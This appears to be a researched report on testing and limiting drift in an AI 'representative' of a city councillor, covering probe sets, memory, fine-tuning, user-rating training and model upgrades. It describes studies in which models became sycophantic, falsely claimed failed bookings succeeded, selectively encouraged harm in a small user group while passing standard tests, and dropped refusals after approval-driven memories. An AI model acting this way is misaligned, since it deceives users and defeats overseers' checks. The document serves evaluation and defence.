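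Park and colleagues compared how consistently people answered 131 GSS questions over two weeks with reliability estimates from studies that had re-interviewed people at two-year intervals. Questions with less consistent answers over two weeks also tended to have less reliable answers in those studies (the correlation was 0.68). Asking the principal everything twice at the start can therefore help an operator see which of her answers may be unsteady later and choose which to recheck first.

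### Building the probe set

The probe set is the fixed collection of questions and decision scenarios that the operator will put to the representative repeatedly. Most topics should be ones people ask about, which the operator can find in the councillor's inbox and the council's agenda. Some should come up rarely but be damaging to get wrong, such as whether she would support a named colleague for leader.

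The probe set also needs topics on which she disagrees with the base model. If she agreed with it on every probe, the representative could lose her entire profile and still pass.

Not every error matters equally, so the principal should divide 100 points among the topics before she sees any results. With *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for the points given to topic *i* and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> for the share of wrong answers on it, the weighted error is

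*E* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*e*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose she gives rent control 40 points and planning, transport and parking 20 each. If the representative is wrong 30% of the time on rent control and 5% of the time on each of the others, the unweighted average error is 11.25%, but the weighted average is 15%. The operator should also keep the separate topic scores, because a single figure can hide a serious failure on one topic.

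Each group of opinion questions should include related decisions. For example, "Do you support rent control?" could be followed by a scenario in which a developer offers 30 affordable flats in return for an exemption from rent limits, and the person must accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. The person's real decisions are even better if the representative has never seen them, and *Work Agents* recommends this kind of test.

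The operator must keep the probes' wording and answers out of the material the representative learns from. Fawaz and colleagues use separate sets of questions to build a profile and to test it. The operator can do the same by collecting more answers than the representative needs and reserving some for testing. The representative should still know that the person supports rent control, but it should not have seen the questions that test whether it can state and apply that position.

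It is also necessary to search for near-duplicate questions. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and excluded 27 duplicated questions. Including them would have raised the interview twins' score from 69.4% to 72.4%.

A system that learns from every conversation can also learn from the test, so the operator should run probes on a temporary copy with saving, consolidation and training switched off, then delete the copy. If the representative reads the principal's email, the sealed answers shouldn't be stored there.

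An operator who plans to repeat the test needs equivalent versions of each item. One version might be about a 6% rent rise in a block built in 1960, and the other about the same rise in a block built in 1970. The principal answers both at the outset, and the operator keeps the pair only if the principal treats the two cases alike. The operator then randomly assigns one item from each pair to version A of the test and the other to version B, and should check that the representative starts with about the same score on each. If B is harder, the drop in score when the operator later switches to it will look like drift.

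### The second sitting

About two weeks after the first sitting, the principal answers the probe set again without seeing her earlier answers or the representative's. Suppose the councillor repeats 68 of 80 answers, a test–retest agreement of 85%. The operator should ask her why the other 12 changed. If she misread a question or changed her mind, the operator adds the corrected or newer answer to the baseline with its date. If she has no settled view, the operator should record that, and count it as an error if the representative confidently picks a side for her.

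Before anyone else talks to the representative, the operator asks it the same questions, several times each, and stores every answer along with the model version, instructions and profile in use. The operator then asks the base model the questions, giving it only the councillor's party and office. All the answers are scored against those she gave in her second sitting, a choice based on Park's two-week comparison.

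Suppose the representative matches 75% of her answers and the base model matches 65%. The starting error is 25%, and the normalised accuracy is 75 / 85 = 0.88. The profile closes (75 − 65) / (85 − 65), or half, of the gap between the base model's 65% and her own consistency of 85%. With only 80 questions, the 75% is uncertain by nine or ten points either way, before accounting for the complications of repeated testing.

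The operator should go through the errors with her before launch. Some will have an obvious cause, such as a missing position or an old speech that contradicts her current view. After correcting the record, the operator should measure again with the other version of the probe set and store that result as the starting point. Questions the representative still gets wrong should stay in the set, marked as wrong at the start, so that nobody later mistakes those errors for drift.

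## How memory and accumulated conversation shift its answers

The councillor's representative can change its answers even when its model weights stay the same, because a few new lines in its input can alter what it tells the next tenant about rent control. Five mechanisms can cause this drift. People may argue with the representative or press it to agree with them. The system may save its own guesses as though the councillor had stated them. Repeated summaries can strip the conditions from her views, and where her view is missing, the base model's default opinion takes its place. Some systems also keep memories because the answers they came from earned approval.

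### Arguments and social pressure

Anyone who argues with the representative adds text to its input. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much such text changes a model's answers. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its input with related text, then asked the question again.

In one task, two models from different companies argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused as unsafe. In another task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words before answering 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

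The researchers counted how often a model switched between supporting and opposing a statement. They also gave it tasks in which each possible action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism, and counted how often the implied position changed.

| Share of cases that changed | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behaviour after reading |
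| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in more than half of the debates. The figure rose to 72.7% when the other model focused on supplying relevant facts. Changing an answer after hearing a good argument may be an improvement for a general assistant, but it is drift for a representative, because the councillor it represents hasn't heard the argument and may not find it convincing.

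After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 did the reverse. In conversations of two to ten rounds, stated beliefs mostly changed early, but behaviour kept changing. A representative might therefore keep telling people that the councillor supports rent control but agree, late in a long negotiation, to exempt a developer, and an operator who tests only its stated opinions would miss the change.

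GPT-5's stated answers moved a net 7.2 percentage points towards the conservative side after it read conservative texts, and 1.4 points the other way after it read progressive ones. Both figures are well below the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many changes cancelled out. Some changes were probably not responses to the text but the random variation that appears whenever a model answers a question twice.

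Filtering the text by topic may not help much. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each survey question, but the shifts did not consistently shrink. They suggest that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific claims about the topic. If that holds for conversations, deleting every message that mentions rent control would not fully protect the councillor's position on it.

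These models were assistants that represented no one and had no record of a person's views to defend, so applying the result to representatives is an inference. A clear statement of the councillor's position in the input might make her representative drift less. Geng and colleagues also measured the shifts immediately after the debate or reading, with the text still in the input, and did not test how long the shifts lasted. A shift can persist after the conversation ends only if the system has saved something.

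Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested agents that could save information they came across. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. They spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents. Agents running MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote their instructions extensively, while those running less capable models mostly left theirs alone. Agents changed much less when their original instructions put security first and required them to verify claims.

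To test whether the rewriting affected safety, the researchers gave a file rewritten by a MiniMax agent to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. Every model resisted the attacks at least slightly better than before the rewriting. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. The direction of the change apparently depended on the audience, so a councillor's representative that spent two days among landlords might save quite different lessons.

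### Agreement prompted by stored memories

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Stored information about the user can make it worse, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their study, 38 American students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would, and each sent an average of 90 messages.

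The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum. Its members had judged the writer of each story to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote each story as a problem any of the students might have and asked five models whether the person had been wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person was at fault in any way. Without information about a user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, which summarised a student's two weeks of conversation, raised this rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

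The complete conversations had less effect than the summaries, raising the rates of the same three models by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Jain and colleagues suggest that the information in the profile may have mattered less than the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer. With GPT-5.1, neither the profile nor the conversations made a significant difference.

*PersistBench*, a test of long-term memory by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), found much higher rates on newer models. The researchers gave 18 models invented memories about a user and asked questions that called for a neutral, factual answer. The median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97% of its answers. In a separate set of questions, the median model used memories from an unrelated part of the user's life in 53% of its answers. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both. But the researchers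 had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. The results therefore show that the weakness is widespread, but they don't measure how often it appears in everyday use.

In these studies, the stored memories described the person asking. A representative may keep a similar profile of each returning visitor, as Delphi's does for visitors who log in. A tenant whose profile records his anger at landlords might hear a more radical version of the councillor's position than a landlord would. The councillor's own record would be unchanged, and a test by someone with no visitor profile would miss the difference.

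The councillor's representative is meant to repeat her own stored views to tenants. But if she privately asks it whether her policy is working, repeating those views only tells her what she already believes. A representative therefore has to use a memory in one conversation and set it aside in another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this skill by checking whether agents ignore, limit, update or use the memories they retrieve.

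### The representative's own guesses

Suppose a tenant asks the councillor's representative about a tax on empty homes, a subject the councillor has never discussed. It replies that she would probably support one, given her views on housing. The system then saves "supports a tax on empty homes", without the word "probably" or any sign that the sentence came from the representative.

The next person to ask gets a firmer answer, which the system may also save. After five such conversations, the store could contain five entries listing her as a supporter of the tax, all based on one guess. A consolidation step that treats repetition as a sign of importance would then move the claim into her profile.

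The quality of the original guesses clearly matters. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe each student's political views from the two weeks of conversation. When the students rated these descriptions, 71% found GPT-4.1 Mini's at least somewhat accurate, and 45% found Claude Sonnet 4's at least somewhat accurate. The remaining cases were not all errors, because the models sometimes declined to guess. Describing someone's general politics is also easier than guessing their position on one tax.

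A representative can store its own guesses as the person's views if it saves statements without recording who made them. If the councillor's representative guessed her view on 40 subjects and was right 70% of the time, it would save 12 positions that she doesn't hold. Jain and colleagues did not store their models' guesses and feed them back, so their study can't show how often a guess comes to be treated as fact.

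An operator who checks the representative's answers against its memory store could easily miss these errors, because the memories came from those answers and would agree with them. The operator can find the errors only by comparing the representative's answers with the councillor's own.

Some people may also deliberately try to get the system to save a view that the person it represents never expressed. Once saved, the false view affects later answers just as an accidental error would, but whoever planted it can choose the subject where it will do the most damage.

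### Qualifications lost in repeated summaries

The councillor might tell her representative that she supports rent limits in buildings more than 30 years old, provided owners can recover the cost of repairs. Successive summaries might shorten this to "supports rent limits in older buildings, with allowance for repairs", then "supports rent limits in older buildings", and then "supports rent control". Each is a fair summary of the version before it, but the last attributes to her a position she has rejected.

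Each rewrite of a memory can lose information, and the losses build up. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new case. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, gave the model correct solutions, and had it write lessons for later use, updating them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same 19 puzzles.

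When the system instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over the whole set, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated piecemeal rewriting caused the decline. In ten repetitions on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Newer models were not immune. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, revise and delete their own memories while they worked through 400 steps of a similar puzzle series:

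| Puzzles solved | Without memory | At the best point | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first. By the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory than without it, but the other three did the same or worse. An operator who tested a representative's memory only briefly could see the improvement and miss the decline.

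Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to several causes. The systems grouped unrelated experiences together, and they wrote lessons without the conditions under which those lessons applied. Lessons from a narrow run of puzzles also fitted those puzzles too closely. The councillor's rent policy lost a condition in the same way, and wrongly grouping experiences would be like merging her views on private rents with her views on council housing. However, these experiments tested puzzle-solving and other practical tasks, and a short opinion may be easier to preserve than a method. But a system that fails a puzzle gets some sign that its lesson is wrong, while a tenant who hears "supports rent control" has no reason to object.

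The speed of the loss depends on how often the system rewrites its notes. If we assume that each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping a particular condition, the condition is more likely gone than not after 35 rewrites (0.98<sup>35</sup> = 0.49). A system that rewrites its notes four times a day would reach that point in nine days.

A system that keeps the original statements can use them to recover a lost condition. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems compress their memories, therefore predicts that errors will stay roughly level in such systems. If a system discards the originals, the paper predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake also affects which passages the system retrieves for the next summary. The paper notes that LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two common tests of long-term memory, don't measure how errors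 build up over many rounds.

### The base model's opinions in the gaps

If the input doesn't contain the councillor's view, the base model answers from its training, and the opinions it learned there aren't neutral. Before reading anything, GPT-5 gave the conservative answer to only about 22% of Geng and colleagues' survey questions. A conservative councillor's representative would therefore tend to make her sound more progressive than she is wherever it lacked her view. Such defaults may also help explain why the *Habermolt* paper found its agents' opinions rather uniform.

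Drift begins when a view that used to reach the model's input stops reaching it, whereas a view missing from the first day is part of the starting error. As the memory store grows, the system has to choose between the passage about rent control and hundreds of newer ones that mention rent. Lowering the priority of older memories makes this worse, since the councillor may have recorded her most considered positions at the start.

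Suppose the retrieval step finds her position in 95% of conversations at launch and in 70% a year later. Suppose also that the representative always states the position correctly when it is in the input, and that the base model happens to give the same answer 30% of the time without it. The share of correct answers would then fall from

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 96.5%

to

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 79%

An operator who inspected the store would find nothing wrong, because the councillor's statement is still there.

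The gap can also become permanent if the system saves one of the base model's answers as the councillor's view, because later searches may find that answer instead of hers.

### Memories kept because they earned approval

Many agents learn by saving records of past tasks and consulting the successful ones when a similar task comes up. This works well when the agent's measure of success matches what the operator wants, but it can also make the agent refuse fewer harmful requests, as Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these memories and 54.4% with them in its input, although its weights had not changed.

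The share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Even so, notes about fixing bugs had made it less likely to refuse unrelated harmful requests. A representative's refusals could weaken in the same way. If the councillor has told hers never to discuss her colleagues' private lives, a memory full of helpful, forthcoming answers might make it less likely to decline.

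User approval can affect an agent more directly. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent that saved its conversations along with the ratings customers gave. They tested it every ten rounds with ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

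Training a model on its own output caused a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues had a model set itself coding problems and train on its attempts to solve them for 200 steps. They tested its safety every ten steps and found that it fell little by little throughout. Every model they tested was less safe after self-training than before. In one of these models, further safety training repaired only part of the damage, raising the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

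There is only thin evidence that saved conversations cause sudden harm while training causes gradual harm. The customer service simulation used one model and only ten test requests at a time, while the self-training experiment used different models and a different safety test. Still, the difference makes sense, because a single saved conversation can start appearing in the input from one day to the next, whereas each training step changes the weights only slightly. A good result at round 50 did not predict what happened by round 60, but the conversation responsible was identifiable from the logs.

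Liu and colleagues repeated the memory test on 11 newer models with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In customer service, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers without the history, but all its answers were unsafe with it. In finance, it gave no unsafe answers with or without the history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields. The choice of base model matters, though 40 constructed cases are too few to rank models with confidence.

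Ratings might reward a representative for being vague. The councillor may have a firm position that half of her visitors dislike, but tenants and landlords could both give high ratings to an answer that she "sees merit on both sides". The system would then save that incorrect answer as an example to follow. Retraining on the same ratings could also build the preference for vagueness into the model's weights.

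Telling models to be careful with their memories helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. The instruction made a few models slightly worse in some fields.

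### How quickly an audience could move a stance

A simple model shows how small changes could accumulate. Put the councillor's support for rent control on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that she and her representative both start at 70. The people who write to it average 50. After each conversation, the system updates its stance *s* by

*s*<sub>new</sub> = *s* + *a*(50 − *s*) + *b*(70 − *s*)

*a* is how strongly the audience pulls the representative's stance, and *b* is how strongly a correction pulls it back to the baseline of 70. With *a* = 0.01 and no correction, each conversation closes 1% of the gap between the representative's stance and its audience's. With *b* = 0.04, the correction also closes 4% of any gap between the representative's stance and the baseline.

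| Conversations | Stance without correction | Stance with a 4% correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| 69 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| 200 | 52.7 | 66.0 |

Without correction, the gap halves after 69 conversations, because 0.99<sup>69</sup> is almost exactly 0.5. A representative as busy as Lennybot would reach that point in less than a day if every conversation updated it this way, though nothing in Delphi's documentation suggests that this happens. No single conversation would look alarming, because each moves the stance by at most 0.2 points.

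The correction slows the drift and then stops it at 66, where the two pulls balance:

(0.01 × 50 + 0.04 × 70) / (0.01 + 0.04) = 66

The audience supplies a fifth of the total pull, so the stance settles at 66, a fifth of the way from 70 to 50. To keep it within one point of the baseline, the correction would have to be 19% per conversation, or 19 times as strong as the audience's pull.

A strong correction can make the representative less accurate if the councillor changes her mind and nobody updates the baseline. If her support fell to 40, the corrected representative would remain at 66, which is 26 points from her view. The uncorrected one would end up near 50, closer to her view but only by chance.

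The figure of 50 is also an average of only the people who choose to write in, who may differ from the city as a whole. If mostly tenants' groups used the representative, their average might be 90, and its stance would rise instead. If the average were 70, the stance would barely move, even though the representative would be just as open to influence.

All these rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. Measuring them would require repeatedly testing a real person's representative as it learned and repeatedly questioning that person. None of the experiments described here did this over months. Jain and colleagues came closest with real users, but their study lasted two weeks and the students were talking to a general chatbot. They expect models to mirror people more strongly over a longer period, but two weeks of data is not enough to establish that.

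Real drift may also be less gradual than in the model, where the stance takes 69 conversations to move ten points. One false line in the councillor's profile, like the one refund in Shao and colleagues' simulation, could move it that far in a single conversation.

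## How retraining, user feedback and a new base model shift its answers

A change in the model's weights is harder to undo than a false line in the memory store. The operator can change the weights by fine-tuning the representative on its conversations. The base model's vendor can also change them by retraining the model on users' ratings or replacing it with a newer one.

### Fine-tuning on conversations

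When an operator fine-tunes a representative with a LoRA adapter, each adapted layer of the model computes

*h* = *W*<sub>0</sub>*x* + *BAx*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *h* is its output and *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original table of weights, which stays fixed. Training changes only *B* and *A*, two much smaller tables. If *W*<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With four columns in *B* and four rows in *A*, the adapter holds 32,768, about 0.2% as many.

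A developer can therefore train a separate adapter for each person on that person's history. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) calls this effective but hard to scale to many users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) instead proposes combining components learned from many users. In such a system, other people's data would also affect the councillor's answers.

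The effect of fine-tuning depends on whose words the model learns to reproduce. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains per-user adapters that rewrite AI-edited text in the user's style. Each adapter takes the AI-edited version as input but learns to predict only the words the user wrote, because predicting both would also teach it the AI's style.

A log of the representative's conversations contains hardly anything the councillor wrote, because the messages come from the representative and whoever it was talking to. If the operator trains the representative on its replies, the representative learns from its own output, as in Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment.

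Retraining a representative on its own conversations can move its answers even if nobody argues with it. Suppose it gives a councillor's position in 70% of conversations about rent control. The operator retrains it after every 50 such conversations, and each new version gives her position exactly as often as it appeared in those 50 logs. Chance alone typically moves the share in 50 logs by about 6.5 points, and the next version starts from the new share. After ten rounds, the typical distance from 70% is about 20 points. Real fine-tuning doesn't copy proportions this exactly, and an operator can mix in older data, so actual drift may be slower. Training on the councillor's own statements instead of the logs avoids the problem.

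### Why training on one subject changes others

The same weights produce the answers on every subject. In a single layer, one training step on an input *x*<sub>1</sub> changes the weights by *ηgx*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>, where *η* is the step size and *g* is the direction in which the output should move. For a different input *x*<sub>2</sub>, the output then changes by

*ηg*(*x*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub>)

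The product in brackets measures how much the two inputs overlap inside the model. If a question about rent control has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0.6 with a question about planning, the planning output moves 60% as far as the rent control output. The planning output doesn't change only if the overlap is zero, which is unlikely when both questions concern housing and the councillor's opinions.

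In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects. From existing collections of paired answers, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value, such as honesty or creativity, and used small adapters to train models to prefer that answer. They did this for 15 values and eight open-weight models, then had the models write about 212 political topics and used another model to label the values in the resulting text.

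| Share of texts expressing the chosen value | Original model | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, before conversational training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo-2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In models already tuned for conversation, a plain instruction had a much larger effect than the adapter. An operator who wants a representative to sound more open-minded may not need to change its weights.

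Combining instruction with training also changed values other than the chosen one. Models trained towards justice also expressed fairness, and those trained towards creativity also expressed innovation. Whatever the chosen value, the models became more empathetic and validating towards the user. They refused harmful requests more often after training in honesty or empathy, and less often after training in deception or violence. Training in creativity reduced refusals even more. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only those scores would have missed the other changes.

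Because Arora and colleagues measured these side effects with the instruction in place, the results can't show how much the weights contributed to them. The labels were also imperfect. Human annotators confirmed the chosen value in 77% of the examples they checked, but in only 38% of those for empathy. A trait such as empathy is also much broader than a position on rent control. Still, the experiment shows a plausible risk that an adapter meant to make the councillor's representative warmer could also make it more likely to endorse whatever a tenant tells it.

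### Forgetting what it learned earlier

Suppose the operator fine-tunes the representative on housing in March and on transport in June. If the June examples contain nothing about housing, the training doesn't penalise the model for getting housing wrong, and may overwrite what the model learned in March. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026), earlier experiments showed that forgetting remains a major problem even with small adapters.

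One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each new round of training. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as particularly practical because it changes only the training data and works with LoRA. For the councillor's representative, the operator would check that she still holds the views in her housing statements, then include those statements in the June training.

Another remedy penalises changes in behaviour. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, leave the model's weights frozen and train small adjustments to its internal signals. A penalty keeps each new task close to the existing behaviour of the adjustment it uses. They report less forgetting than with strong LoRA-based methods. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

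KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose the old version of a representative supports rent control in 90% of its answers and opposes it in 10%. The divergence is 0.23 if the new version supports it in 60% of answers, but 0.011 if the new version supports it in 85%. A penalty that compares each version with the previous one could therefore let support fall from 90% to 60% in six steps of five points, with the six divergences adding up to only about 0.04. If the system retrains repeatedly, the operator should instead compare each version with one that the councillor has checked, and replace that reference version if she changes her mind.

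Retraining doesn't always cause much forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little of it when large pretrained robot-control models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving rewards. Removing any one of several factors that had limited forgetting brought it back. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which pretraining reduced forgetting in language models but didn't eliminate it. All this research concerns skills and tasks. Forgetting the councillor's view can be harder to notice than forgetting how to open a drawer, because the representative can still give a fluent answer.

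### Training on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. When the raters are the people who talk to a representative, the reward measures how much they like its answers, not whether those answers match the principal's views.

Suppose that 60% of the people who write to the councillor's representative are tenants and 40% are landlords. Tenants approve of 90% of answers that support rent control outright and 20% of answers that oppose it. These figures are reversed for landlords. Both groups approve of half the answers that state her actual position, which is to limit rents only in older buildings.

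| What the representative does | Average approval |
| --- | --- |
| States her actual position to everyone | 50% |
| Supports rent control outright to everyone | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% |
| Tells each group what it wants to hear | 90% |

Training on approval would favour the third strategy, in which the councillor appears to hold two opposite views.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behaviour by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users over several rounds. When users asked political questions, the model inferred their opinions from the wording and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

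In one experiment with therapy-like conversations, researchers made only 2% of users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. A few test conversations with a representative could likewise miss what it tells a small group of visitors.

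Countermeasures only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. A filter that removed harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues expected separate adapters for individual users to make these effects worse. Their prediction applies best to a representative rated by the person it represents, because an adapter trained on many visitors' ratings is fitted to many different tastes. The experiment involved no real users, so it shows that training on approval can produce these effects, but not how often it does in practice.

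### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The following year, OpenAI's GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that included training on user ratings. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier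 that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had also helped train the update, so it was not an independent check on the result. An operator who trains a representative on visitors' ratings needs another check, such as comparing its answers with the principal's.

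Later research has complicated the explanation that people reward flattery and models learn to provide it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports it in part by analysing how optimisation can turn flaws in human ratings into a preference for agreement over correctness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before RLHF. An early study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a later test did not find it in OpenAI's base models.

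*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. Agreeing in such cases suits a general assistant, but it can be a mistake for a representative, which should report the councillor's view even when a visitor has the better argument.

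### What happened to Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is a common example of users corrupting a system that learns from them. It posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft presented Tay as a system that learned, writing on its website that the more people chatted with Tay, "the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). In his apology, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. A spokesperson attributed Tay's messages to users who abused its "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

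These statements don't establish that the conversations changed Tay's weights during those 16 hours, though people often assume they did. *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media* (Raicu) says that users deliberately mis-trained the bot, and *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) calls Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Tay posted many of the offensive tweets because users told it to repeat after them, which a program can do without learning. Other tweets didn't come from such requests. For example, its reply that the Holocaust "was made up" might have come from its original training data, stored tweets or updated weights.

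The operator of a representative needs a different repair for each explanation. Disabling a repeat command would fix the first kind of failure, but it wouldn't remove a false view from the memory store or the weights.

### When the vendor changes the base model

During the GPT-4o episode, a representative running inside ChatGPT would have had a different base model for a few days, even though nobody had edited its memory. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. More often, a vendor replaces an old model with a new one, and the operator loads the existing profile and memories into the new model.

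A new base model can derive a different position from the same notes, because the notes never settle every question. Suppose the councillor's profile reads "supports rent limits in buildings more than 30 years old", and a tenant asks about flats built five years ago inside a 1950s warehouse. One model might go by the age of the walls and answer that she supports a limit, while another might go by the age of the flats and answer that she opposes it. Where the notes contain nothing relevant, the new model's answers reflect its own default opinions.

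Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether notes keep an agent's behaviour stable when its model changes. They gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding workplace assistant, with three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The models then chose what to do in 96 workplace situations, each followed by a challenge to their first choice.

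| Model | Choices that followed the rules, with notes | Change caused by the notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

The notes had a clear effect only on Gemma, and telling the models that their infrastructure had changed and that they should keep to their principles made no significant difference. Replacing GLM with Gemma changed the result by 3.3 points, while rerunning the same model changed it by at most 0.8. Yet before seeing the situations, every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. So asking a representative whether it still stands for the councillor's views is a poor test after an upgrade.

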